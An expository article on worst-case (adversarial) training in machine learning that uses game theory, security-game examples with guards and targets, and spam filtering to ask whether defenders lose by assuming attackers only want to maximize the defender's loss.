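# Worst-case training against attackers who have goals of their own

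## What worst-case training assumes about the attacker

Worst-case training, better known as adversarial training, is a way to build a machine-learning model that keeps working when someone tampers with its inputs. The defender, meaning the people who train and deploy the model, looks for the version that does best when an opponent changes every input in the most damaging way a fixed limit allows. Researchers have applied the idea to image classifiers, spam filters and language models.

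Worst-case training assumes an imaginary attacker whose only goal is to maximize the defender's losses. Real attackers usually have more specific goals, such as making a fraudulent payment or getting spam into someone's inbox. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters and what a defender gives up by ignoring it.

### Small changes, large errors

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a label such as "panda." During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers using examples whose correct label y is known. A loss function scores each prediction, with lower scores for better ones. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training normally uses a smoother version, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives "panda" a probability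 of 90% on a panda photograph, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives "panda" 1%, the loss is about 4.6.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on examples as they come, which leaves models vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by .007, in whichever direction raised the loss of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. On the scale GoogLeNet uses, .007 is the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. The photograph looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now classified it as a gibbon.

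If a model computes a score as a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m, then shifting each input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the score by ε × m × n. Each pixel contributes little, but an image has so many pixels that the total change can be large.

### The worst-case objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the remedy in the form that most later work uses. Write f for the model, δ for a change to the input, and Δ for the set of changes open to the attacker. The defender then solves

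min over f of E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(y, f(x + δ)) ]

where E is the average over inputs and their correct labels.

In the panda example, let Δ contain every change that moves no pixel by more than .007. The formula's inner step holds the model fixed and searches Δ for the change that makes the loss largest. In practice, a program starts from a random point within the limit, takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has moved too far, and repeats. The resulting picture still looks like a panda, but the model gives "panda" the lowest probability the search found. The outer step keeps the correct label "panda" and adjusts the model to lower the loss on this altered picture. Then the search begins again against the adjusted model.

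The training does make networks harder to fool. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network misread 89.4% of digits altered by a one-step attack, while the same kind of network trained on such digits misread 17.9%. The objective also covers more than one attack, because if the loss is small for the worst change in Δ, it is small for every change in Δ, and so, as Mądry and colleagues put it, "no allowed attack will fool the network." However, the search for the worst change can miss the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the search comes close to the maximum.

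### What the attacker can do, and what the attacker wants

The inner maximum includes two assumptions about the attacker. The set Δ describes what the attacker can do, and the quantity to be maximized describes what the attacker wants. Worst-case training uses the defender's own loss as that quantity. The logarithmic loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so the imagined attacker doesn't care whether the remaining probability goes to "gibbon" or "toaster".

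Security researchers routinely separate an attacker's abilities from its goals. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model, which states what a defense should withstand, as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Knowledge can reasonably be counted as a capability, as it is in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), along with limits on the attacker's changes and computing effort. The worst-case objective assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the finished model when choosing δ.

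Most criticism of worst-case training concerns Δ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a cap on pixel changes "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity," though the cap does make the attacker's power explicit and reproducible. For malware, the cap may be irrelevant. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker there needs a program that still does its damage and evades the detector, however different its code looks. Other attackers corrupt the training data, and hardening a model against altered inputs does not necessarily help with that. These problems are serious, but they concern the attacker's ability, and the subject here is the other assumption, about the attacker's goals.

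Attackers' goals are awkward to handle in worst-case training because they have no natural order. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) ranks attackers from weakest to strongest by position and by knowledge, but leaves the goal axis unordered. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's abilities can assume greater ones, since anyone able to move a pixel by .02 can also move it by .007. But an attacker who wants to steal private data is neither a stronger nor a weaker version of one who wants to crash the service. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey covering robots and similar systems, warns that attack success rates cannot be compared directly across objectives. Worst-case training gets around this problem by using a loss-maximizing attacker to represent all the others.

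This device is older than machine learning. Mądry and colleagues trace their objective to the statistician Abraham Wald. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game* defines such a game as one between the statistician and nature, in which nature's payoff is the statistician's loss. This assumption can't misrepresent nature's goals, because nature has none, but it can misrepresent the goals of a spammer or a fraudster.

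Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, write those wants into the formula. Their attacker has the same set Δ but a separate utility u, a table that says how much each output is worth to the attacker for each correct label. The attacker picks

δ_u = the δ in Δ that maximizes u(y, f(x + δ))

and the defender minimizes the average loss on x + δ_u. One of their examples is an attacker who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic, and who gains more from some confusions than from others. The table below gives a simplified case with invented values, for a stop sign.

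| Model's output | Defender's loss | Worth to a loss-maximizing attacker | Worth to an attacker who wants "yield" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed limit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No left turn | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A classifier with ten classes can mistake one class for another in 90 ways. A loss-maximizing attacker benefits from all 90, while an attacker with one target per class benefits from only ten.

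The last column describes a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model gives a chosen output, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds on any wrong output. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes the two conditions as C(x′) = y* and C(x′) ≠ y, where C is the classifier, x′ the altered input, y* the target and y the correct label. A thief who writes their own address on a parcel makes a targeted attack, while a vandal who smudges the address so that the parcel goes anywhere else makes an untargeted one. Researchers often treat the difference as harmless. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) studies untargeted attacks, in which all wrong labels have similar value to the attacker, and takes robustness against them to cover targeted attacks too, but that inference doesn't show what is given up to get the broader protection.

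### Some terms from game theory

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. When two people play cards for money, for example, every dollar one wins is a dollar the other loses. In a general-sum game, the two sides' interests may conflict only in part. A buyer and a seller haggling over a used car disagree about the price, but they may both prefer a sale to no sale.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If you want to meet a friend who is waiting at the north entrance of the station, your best response is to go there.

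A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player is making a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. A game can have more than one equilibrium. For example, everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first, and the other sees the commitment and makes a best response. The first player chooses with that response in mind. For example, a sensible shop owner sets prices by anticipating what customers will buy once they see them.

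A player can gain a lot by moving first. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small example game in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the row player chooses Up, which gives a higher payoff in either column. The column player foresees this and chooses Left, and each gets 1. If the row player instead commits to Down before the column player moves, the column player does better with Right, and the row player gets 2. If the row player commits to choosing at random, with Down very slightly more likely than Up, the row player's average is close to 2.5.

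A row player who prepared for the worst column would choose Up and guarantee a payoff of at least 1. That is the right choice against an opponent who cares only about hurting the row player, and who would answer Down with Left and leave the row player with 0. The better results depend on the column player having interests of their own and on the row player knowing them. Conitzer explains that in two-player zero-sum games, the Stackelberg, Nash and worst-case strategies coincide once players may randomize.

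A defender who deploys a model usually commits to it before the attacker acts. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, point out that playing a Nash equilibrium is safe only if the attacker has no information about the model, and an attacker who can send it test inputs has some. The worst-case objective already has the Stackelberg order of moves, with the model chosen first and the attack second. It differs from a Stackelberg game against a real attacker in that it replaces the attacker's utility with the defender's loss.

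*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also presents a "non-zero-sum" form of adversarial training, but the term there refers to the mismatch between the error rate and the smoother loss that programs maximize in its place. The attacker in that work still aims to cause an error of any kind.

### The argument against preparing for the worst

Against opponents who look after their own interests, wrote Brückner and Scheffer, in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, the worst-case solution is "overly pessimistic." Email fraud was among their later examples of a goal that only partly opposes the defender's. Ehrenberg and colleagues make the same complaint about image classifiers, and Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, about language models, where they describe attacker and defender as having "distinct, not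 perfectly opposed objectives." Put together, the case has four premises:

1. Real attackers do not maximize the defender's loss.
2. The worst-case value, meaning the best result the defender can guarantee whatever the attacker does, therefore understates what the defender can get.
3. Training for the worst case costs the defender accuracy on ordinary inputs, or protection against the attacks that actually come.
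4. The defender knows enough about attackers' goals to do better.

It is plausible that real attackers benefit only from certain errors, but this isn't true of all of them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, reports that the identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or held up pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits. They gained nothing when a check made a different error and wrongly turned away an honest applicant. But the taxonomy also includes attackers who want to disrupt a service for its other users, and these are much closer to the attacker that worst-case training assumes.

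Worst-case training can understate how well a defender will perform without making the defender perform worse. An engineer may certify a bridge for ten tons when it would carry fifteen. The low figure does no harm by itself, but there is a loss if the same steel could have made a bridge better suited to its actual traffic. Showing that worst-case training hurts the defender therefore requires evidence that another way of training would have served the defender better.

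Most of the dispute is about what the defender knows. Brückner and Scheffer gave two reasons to prepare for the worst anyway: the opponent may be malicious, or the defender may have no information about the opponent's goals. Ehrenberg and colleagues make the second reason precise. They show that, for attackers whose gains depend only on the correct label and the model's output, worst-case training amounts to preparing for every possible utility at once. On this reading, a defender who doesn't know what attackers want can use the method without believing that any of them wants to maximize the loss.

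The argument does not apply to some uses of worst-case analysis, because they involve no attacker. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst input may find it. The following sections test the four premises in turn for defenders who do face attackers.

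## The worst-case value as a floor on what the defender gets

The second premise is correct that the worst-case value often understates what the defender can get. Small games with guards and targets make it easiest to see how much of the difference is a real loss, because anyone can calculate every payoff exactly.

### The floor in three lines

Let a(x, j) be the defender's average payoff when the defender uses strategy x and the attacker takes action j. The strategy might be a deployed model or a random patrol schedule, and the action might be an altered image or a choice of building to rob. The worst-case value is

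v = max over x of ( min over j of a(x, j) )

Let w be a strategy that achieves it. Game theorists call w a maximin strategy, and Conitzer describes the player who uses it as extremely conservative, someone who assumes the opponent will always manage to find the most damaging reply. The proof that v is a floor takes three lines:

1. Whatever allowed action j the attacker takes, a(w, j) is at least as large as the smallest payoff that w can receive from any allowed action.
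2. That smallest payoff is v, because w achieves the worst-case value.
3. An attacker who picks actions at random, or by any other rule, gives the defender an average of payoffs that are all at least v, so the average is at least v too.

The proof doesn't use the attacker's utility, so the floor holds against a spammer, a vandal or someone who acts at random. In worst-case training the defender counts losses instead of payoffs, so the floor becomes a ceiling on the average loss. No attacker who stays within the set Δ of allowed changes can push that loss above the worst-case value.

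The proof concerns averages, so a guard who protects a building six nights in eleven can still lose everything on one of the other nights. It also doesn't cover an attacker who can change more pixels than Δ allows. Finally, the floor v applies to w itself. A neural network that only approximates w after training may have a lower floor. Its floor is its payoff against the action that damages that network most.

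### Slack and the cost of conservatism

Now suppose the real attacker sees the defender's strategy x and makes a best response according to the attacker's own utility. Write r(x) for what the defender then gets, and s for the highest r(x) that any strategy can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The distance between the floor and the best attainable result is

s − v = ( r(w) − v ) + ( s − r(w) )

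The first bracket is the slack in the guarantee, which is how much better the worst-case strategy does against the real attacker than the guaranteed value v. The second is the loss from conservatism, which is how much more the defender could have got by preparing for the real attacker. Neither can be negative, because v is the least the worst-case strategy can get and s is the most any strategy can get against the real attacker.

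A game in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) has both. They study games in which a defender spreads a few guards over several targets and an attacker picks one to attack. Their models came out of real deployments, such as police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport. Guarding the target under attack always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two sides may value the targets quite differently. For example, an attacker may care about a target's propaganda value or the cost of the attack, even if neither matters much to the defender.

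This game has one guard and two targets. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

| | Guard there | Guard elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on target 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Attack on target 2 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |

The payoffs come from Korzhyk and colleagues, and the other numbers are calculated from them. If the guard spends a share c of the time at target 1, an attack there gives the defender c, and an attack on target 2 gives 3 − c. The first payoff is always smaller, so a defender preparing for the worst sets c to 1 and guards target 1 all the time. That guarantees a payoff of 1. But the attacker always attacks target 2, which gives it at least 2, while target 1 gives it at most 1. The worst-case defender therefore gets 2, while a defender who understood the attacker would have moved the guard to target 2 and got 3. Of the gap of 2 between the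 guaranteed payoff and the best one, half is slack in the guarantee and half is lost to conservatism.

Attacking target 1 is a strongly dominated action for this attacker, meaning that some other choice is better whatever the defender does. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) point out in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* that adding such an action can lower the worst-case value without changing the Nash or Stackelberg payoffs. Without target 1, the floor in this game would be 3.

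There is reason to train differently only if another classifier would do better against the attackers the defender actually faces. An image classifier that Ehrenberg and colleagues trained for the worst case was right 45.5% of the time against a loss-maximizing attacker, and an average of 69.9% of the time against attackers with one target per class. This slack of 24 points shows that the guarantee was pessimistic, but not that another classifier would have scored above 69.9% against those same attackers.

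### One guard and three targets

Slack and the defender's loss can also be completely unrelated. Korzhyk and colleagues give a second game in which the attacker likes three targets equally but the defender prefers to make an arrest in one particular place.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if the guard is there | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Defender, if the guard is elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
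| Attacker, if the guard is there | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, if the guard is elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The paper reports two ways to divide the guard's time. A split of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 gives the defender the highest guaranteed payoff, while 1/3 each minimizes the attacker's best payoff. The paper doesn't give the defender's payoff from each split, but it can be calculated from the table.

If the three shares are c₁, c₂ and c₃, attacks on the three targets give the defender c₁, 2c₂ and 3c₃ on average. To make the smallest of these as large as possible, the defender sets all three averages equal to some number v. Then c₁ = v, c₂ = v/2 and c₃ = v/3, which add up to 11v/6. With only one guard, the shares must add up to 1, so v is 6/11, or about 0.55. No other division guarantees more, because getting above 6/11 at every target would take larger shares at all three, and the total would exceed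 1.

The real attacker chooses the least guarded target. Under the worst-case division that is target 3, where the guard spends 2/11 of the time. The defender catches the attacker there with probability 2/11 and gets 3 for a catch, an average of 6/11. This equals the guarantee, so the slack is zero.

With equal shares, the attacker has a 2/3 chance of success at every target and so no reason to prefer one. The defender would rather the attacker chose target 3, and can bring this about by guarding it slightly less than the others. If the shares are 33.5%, 33.5% and 33%, the attacker succeeds 67% of the time at target 3 and 66.5% of the time elsewhere, so the attacker chooses target 3. The defender makes an arrest there 33% of the time, and each arrest is worth 3, so the defender gets 0.99 on average. Smaller shifts bring this average as close to 1 as the defender likes. It can't go above 1,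 because the attacker chooses the least guarded target, which never has more than a third of the guard's time, and no arrest is worth more than 3.

| Guard's time at targets 1, 2, 3 | Defender's payoff if the attack is on 1, 2, 3 | Against the real attacker | Against a loss-maximizing attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 6/11, 6/11, 6/11 | 6/11 | 6/11 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3 to 1, depending on the tie | 1/3 |
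| 33.5%, 33.5%, 33% | 0.335, 0.67, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.335 |

The loss from conservatism is therefore 1 − 6/11 = 5/11, or about 0.45. The worst-case defender gets little more than half of what was available, but slack doesn't show this loss because the guarantee was an accurate forecast of what the defender got.

Against a loss-maximizing attacker, the equal division gives the defender only 1/3, because the attacker would go to target 1, where an arrest is worth least. This falls below the worst-case floor by 7/33, or about 0.21. A defender choosing between the two divisions should still prefer the equal one, with its tiny shift, unless the chance of facing a loss-maximizing attacker is above 15/22, or about 68%.

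### Minimizing the attacker's payoff is a different aim

The worst-case division is more cautious than the equal division, but it lets the real attacker succeed 9 times in 11, compared with 2 times in 3 under the equal division. This happens because the worst-case division maximizes the defender's smallest payoff, while the equal division minimizes the attacker's largest payoff. These would be the same problem if one side's gain were always the other's loss, but that isn't the case here.

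To guarantee 6/11, the defender has to spend more than half of the guard's time protecting target 1, because an arrest there is worth so little. But the attacker has no special interest in target 1, and only the defender cares how little an arrest there is worth. To hold the attacker's payoff down, the defender can ignore the value of arrests and make every target equally unattractive to the attacker. The value of arrests matters only at the end, when the defender decides which way to break the tie between targets.

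There are thus two ways to turn this conflict into a zero-sum game. Worst-case training keeps the defender's payoffs and replaces the attacker with one who wants the opposite. The other method keeps the attacker's payoffs and assumes the defender only wants to minimize them. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, in their security games, this second method finds exactly the strategies the defender can play in a Nash equilibrium. If guards can cover any part of their assigned route, these include every Stackelberg strategy. Suppose a division of guards left the attacker with more than the least the defender could hold them to. The defender could then increase protection on all of the attacker's favorite targets while keeping them the favorites. Protecting the target under attack always helps the defender, so the original division wasn't a Stackelberg strategy.

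But minimizing the attacker's payoff isn't always a safe rule. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with a game in which one guard must travel a fixed route, covering either both targets 1 and 2 or both targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants targets 3 and 4.

| | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Target 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
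| Target 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Guarding the first pair all the time holds the attacker's payoff down to 3, but it also makes target 2 the attacker's best choice, and the defender gets −2. If the guard spends just under half the time on the first pair, the attacker's payoff rises to about 3.5, but the attacker prefers target 1 and the defender gets about 9.5. In this game the worst-case strategy has the same flaw as trying to hurt the attacker, because target 2 is also where the defender has most to lose. It gives the defender about 11.5 less than guarding the first pair just under half the time.

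### Worst-case, Nash and Stackelberg payoffs in order

For the defender, the three solutions from the first section always come in the same order, given one assumption about ties:

worst-case value ≤ Nash payoff ≤ Stackelberg payoff

The first inequality holds because the defender's Nash equilibrium strategy is a best response to the attacker's. It does at least as well against that attacker as the worst-case strategy w, which never gets less than v. For the second inequality, Korzhyk and colleagues give an argument they credit to von Stengel and Zamir. A defender who moves first can always commit to the Nash strategy. The attacker then picks a best response, and the usual assumption is that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor. The defender therefore gets at least the Nash payoff, and may get more by committing to a different strategy.

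The Nash payoff can equal either the worst-case value or the Stackelberg payoff. In the first guard game, with two targets, the worst-case value is 1 and the other two payoffs are both 3. In the three-target game, the worst-case value and the Nash payoff are both 6/11, and the Stackelberg payoff is 1. The defender also divides the guard's time equally in the Nash equilibrium, but an attacker who can't see the division doesn't respond to a tiny shift in it. This attacker chooses the three targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, according to a formula that Korzhyk and colleagues derive. Against that mixture, any division of the guard's time gives the defender 6/11, including the worst-case one. In this game, then, the worst-case value is lower than the defender's equilibrium payoff only when the defender moves first and the attacker sees the move.

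The defender can get much more than the worst-case value when the players have some interests in common. In a game called the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that the worst-case value and the only Nash payoff are both 2, while a player who can commit to a random choice among 97, 99 and 100 gets 98⅓.

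The assumption about ties matters. In an example from Leonardos and Melolidakis, the column player gets 1 whatever happens. The numbers are the row player's payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | −1 | 2 |
| Down | −2 | 0 |

The row player should choose Up, and the column player has no reason to prefer either column. In one Nash equilibrium, the column player chooses Right and the row player gets 2. But a row player who commits to Up can only be sure of −1, so committing can yield less than a Nash equilibrium if ties go against the player who moves first. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) therefore states its result for the whole set of payoffs the first mover may receive. The highest and lowest of these are at least as good as the highest and lowest Nash payoffs, respectively.

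Von Stengel and Zamir found that for almost all payoff tables, the highest and lowest of the first mover's payoffs are the same, because a tiny change of strategy breaks the tie in the right direction. The shift away from target 3 broke the tie this way. But such a commitment can be fragile. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that when payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and the best commitment involves randomizing, the other player almost surely has an equally good reply that leaves the first mover worse off. With the guard's time split 33.5%, 33.5% and 33%, an attacker who chose target 1 instead would give up half a percentage point of success, and the defender would lose about two-thirds of the payoff.

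Ties are also common in image classification, where many outputs may be worth nothing to the attacker. The attacker who wants a stop sign to read as "yield" gains nothing from any other output. If no allowed change produces "yield", this attacker does equally well by leaving the sign alone or by making it read as a speed-limit sign. If such ties always went against the defender, this attacker would cause an error whenever one was possible, just as a loss-maximizing attacker would, and there would be no gap in accuracy. The argument for a gap therefore depends on the assumption that attackers with nothing to gain leave the input alone. That is reasonable, since tampering with a road sign takes effort and risks arrest.

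The three solutions also require different knowledge. The defender needs only its own payoffs to find the worst-case strategy, but needs the attacker's payoffs too to find a Stackelberg strategy. The attacker in the Stackelberg model only has to observe the defender's strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker can't observe that strategy and has to work it out from the defender's payoffs, an assumption Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice.

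### When there is no gap

The values v and s are equal if, for every strategy the defender might use, the attacker's best response is also the action that hurts the defender most. In that case, r(x) is the smallest payoff x can receive, and the strategy that maximizes it is the worst-case strategy. The attacker's own interests can lead it to the most harmful action even if it doesn't want to hurt the defender.

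Another guard game has one guard and two targets. The defender gets 1 for an arrest at target 1, 2 for an arrest at target 2, and 0 if the attacker escapes. If the guard spends a share c of the time at target 1 and the rest at target 2, the defender gets c on average when target 1 is attacked and 2(1 − c) when target 2 is attacked. These are equal when c is 2/3, so the floor is 2/3. The table varies the attacker's interests, and in one row the defender's payoffs, to show when the defender can do better than the floor. All the attackers are invented.

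| Change to the game | Floor | Best attainable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's payoff is minus the defender's | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Attacker's payoff is 4 minus twice the defender's | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Attacker gets 10 for escaping, 1 if caught at target 1, 0 if caught at target 2 | 2/3 | 18/19 | about 0.28 |
| As in the first row, but guarding target 2 costs the defender 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
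| As in the first row, but attacking target 1 costs the attacker 0.5 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

In the first row the payoffs are exactly opposed, so the attacker maximizes the defender's loss. The second row multiplies the attacker's payoffs by a positive number and adds a constant. This doesn't change what the attacker does, just as measuring in miles instead of kilometers doesn't change which route is shortest.

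In the third row, the attacker still ranks the three outcomes in the opposite order from the defender, but the defender can get almost half as much again as the floor. This attacker cares a great deal about escaping and very little about where an arrest takes place. If the guard spends slightly more than 10/19 of the time at target 1, the attacker prefers target 2, and the defender gets nearly 2 × 9/19 = 18/19. Opposite rankings of the outcomes don't hold the defender to the floor once the defender randomizes, because the attacker then compares gambles, and the sizes of the payoffs matter. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves that two players have opposite preferences over all such gambles exactly when one player's payoff equals a constant minus a positive multiple of the other's. Game theorists had relied on this claim since the 1950s,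 but nobody published a proof, even for games with finitely many actions, until 2009.

Many classifiers always give the same label to the same image. If the attacker also knows which label each change will produce, only the attacker's ranking of the labels matters. Suppose an attacker values having a stop sign labeled "yield" at 1, any other wrong sign at 0.5, and "stop" at 0. This attacker prefers "yield" but will cause any error rather than none. If the defender cares only about accuracy, the gap is zero, because this attacker causes an error whenever the loss-maximizing attacker would. The gap can return if the defender considers some errors worse than others. Labeling a stop sign as a speed limit may be much more dangerous than labeling it "yield", and an attacker who prefers "yield" would then do less than the greatest possible harm.

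The fourth and fifth rows both add a cost of 0.5, but only one of them creates a gap. When the defender pays to guard target 2, the attacker gains nothing from the expense, so the game is no longer zero-sum. But the defender pays the same amount wherever the attack comes, so the cost can't affect which attack hurts most. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) describes games with this structure, called row-constant games, in which the two players' payoffs add up to an amount that depends only on the first player's action. If the defender is the first player, the attacker's best response is always the one that maximizes the defender's loss. A company's spending on its spam filter is a cost of this kind, as long as it doesn't depend on what spammers do.

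When attacking target 1 reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.5, target 2 becomes more attractive. The defender can then guard target 2 up to half of the time before the attacker switches to target 1. Catching the attacker at target 2 half of the time gives the defender an average payoff of 1. The worst-case defender ignores the attacker's penalty, guards target 1 two-thirds of the time, and gets 2/3. *Two-Person Additively-Separable Sum Games* (2025) studies games of this general form, in which each player's payoff has a zero-sum part and a part that the other player can't affect.

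The last game also tests a well-known generalization of zero-sum games. Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, introduced a class of games that keep many of the convenient properties of zero-sum games. As Korzhyk and colleagues state the condition, if A is the table of the defender's payoffs and B the table of the attacker's, there must be positive numbers p and q such that

pA + qB = U + V

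where U depends only on the defender's action and V only on the attacker's. The three-target game fails this test. If a table is the sum of a row term and a column term, then the difference between two rows is the same in every column. With one row for each place the guard can be, the first two rows of pA + qB are p, q, q and q, 2p, q. Their differences are p − q, q − 2p and 0, which are all equal only if p and q are both zero.

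The game with the attack cost meets the Moulin–Vial condition. Its two payoff tables sum to −0.5 for every attack on target 1 and 0 for every attack on target 2, so the sum depends only on the attacker's action. Yet the game has a gap of 1/3, so meeting the condition does not guarantee that the defender loses nothing by preparing for the worst case. Leonardos and Melolidakis reach the same conclusion with a game that is strategically zero-sum for the more trivial reason that one player has a strongly dominated action. In that game, the worst-case value and the Nash payoff are both 0, but committing first yields 2.5.

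The condition doesn't close the gap because Moulin and Vial designed it to answer a different question, which was when players could improve on a Nash equilibrium by coordinating their random choices. In a Nash equilibrium the defender takes the attacker's action as given, so adding a bonus that depends only on that action doesn't change what the defender does. A defender who commits first can influence the attacker's action, so the bonus becomes worth pursuing. Leonardos and Melolidakis illustrate this by subtracting 8 from the first mover's payoffs in one column of a table. Both players' best responses stay the same, and the only Nash payoff is still 3, but the payoff from committing first falls from 9⅓ to 3.

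A stricter condition does guarantee a zero gap. Whenever one player changes action alone, a change that benefits that player must never benefit the other, and a change that leaves that player's payoff the same must also leave the other's the same. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that in such games, known as weakly unilaterally competitive games, the worst-case, Nash and Stackelberg payoffs all coincide. The three-target game violates the second part of the condition, since an attacker facing equal shares can triple the defender's payoff by moving from target 1 to target 3 without changing its own.

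This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Leonardos and Melolidakis give a game in which the attacker sometimes spares the defender and the gap is still zero:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | −2, 1 | −10, 0 |

If the defender chooses Down, the attacker prefers Left, and the defender gets −2 instead of −10. But Up is better for the defender in either column, and the attacker responds to Up with Right, the worst case for the defender. The defender then gets 0, which is the floor, and no mixture of Up and Down does better. The attacker's restraint doesn't help the defender because it only applies after Down, which the defender shouldn't choose.

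### Two classes, one of them hostile

With ten classes, an attacker may want a particular one of the nine wrong labels. A spam filter has only two labels, so each message has only one wrong label. For spam messages, then, a spammer trying to get past the filter wants the same error that a loss-maximizing attacker would cause.

The difference comes from the legitimate messages. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) notes that an attacker disguises spam as ordinary mail and never the reverse. But worst-case training alters messages of both classes, so it also prepares the filter for legitimate mail disguised as spam.

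An invented example shows the harm this can do. Suppose a filter blocks any message with at least t suspicious words. Out of 100 messages, 60 are legitimate with four suspicious words each, 10 are spam with eight each, and 30 are spam with twelve each. A sender can add or remove up to three suspicious words.

A defender preparing for the worst must assume that legitimate senders will add three suspicious words, which brings their messages up to seven. Any threshold of seven or lower would then block all 60 legitimate messages. The best choice is a threshold of eight or nine, which protects the legitimate mail and still catches the 30 worst spam messages, because they have nine suspicious words even after their senders remove three. The other 10 spam messages drop from eight words to five and get through. The filter classifies 90 of the 100 messages correctly, and this is the worst-case value.

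Against the real senders, the same filter still gets 90 of 100 messages right. Legitimate messages stay at four suspicious words, far below the threshold, but this doesn't help because the filter's only errors are on spam. If the defender knew that only spammers change their messages, it could set the threshold at five and get every message right, since all the spam would still have at least five suspicious words. The slack is zero, and conservatism adds 10 errors per 100 messages.

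Legitimate senders may even help the filter. Strategic classification studies people who change their details to get a favorable decision, and its usual model has everyone wanting the same label. Ehrenberg and colleagues point out that only those who don't deserve that label are working against the classifier, while the others are cooperating with it. An honest sender who learns that certain words cause trouble can remove them, making the message less like spam, whereas worst-case training assumes the same sender would add more of them.

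## Spam senders, whose interests only partly oppose the filter's

An honest sender who drops suspicious words helps the filter, and some of the earliest research on attackers with goals of their own models this mathematically. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer described spam filtering as a "prediction game" between a filter and email senders, in which the filter moves first. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, analyzed a version in which both sides move at once. Both papers test their alternatives to worst-case filters on real email.

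### What the filter and the senders pay

The filter describes each message by a list of numbers x, based on the words in it. It multiplies these by its weights w and adds them up to get a score s, and it blocks the message if the score is positive. Let y be 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Senders can change x to x′, which changes the score to s′. In the main version of the game, the two sides' costs are

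filter's cost = average of log(1 + e^(−y s′)) + (r/2) ‖w‖²

senders' cost = average of log(1 + e^(s′)) + (ρ/2) × average of ‖x′ − x‖²

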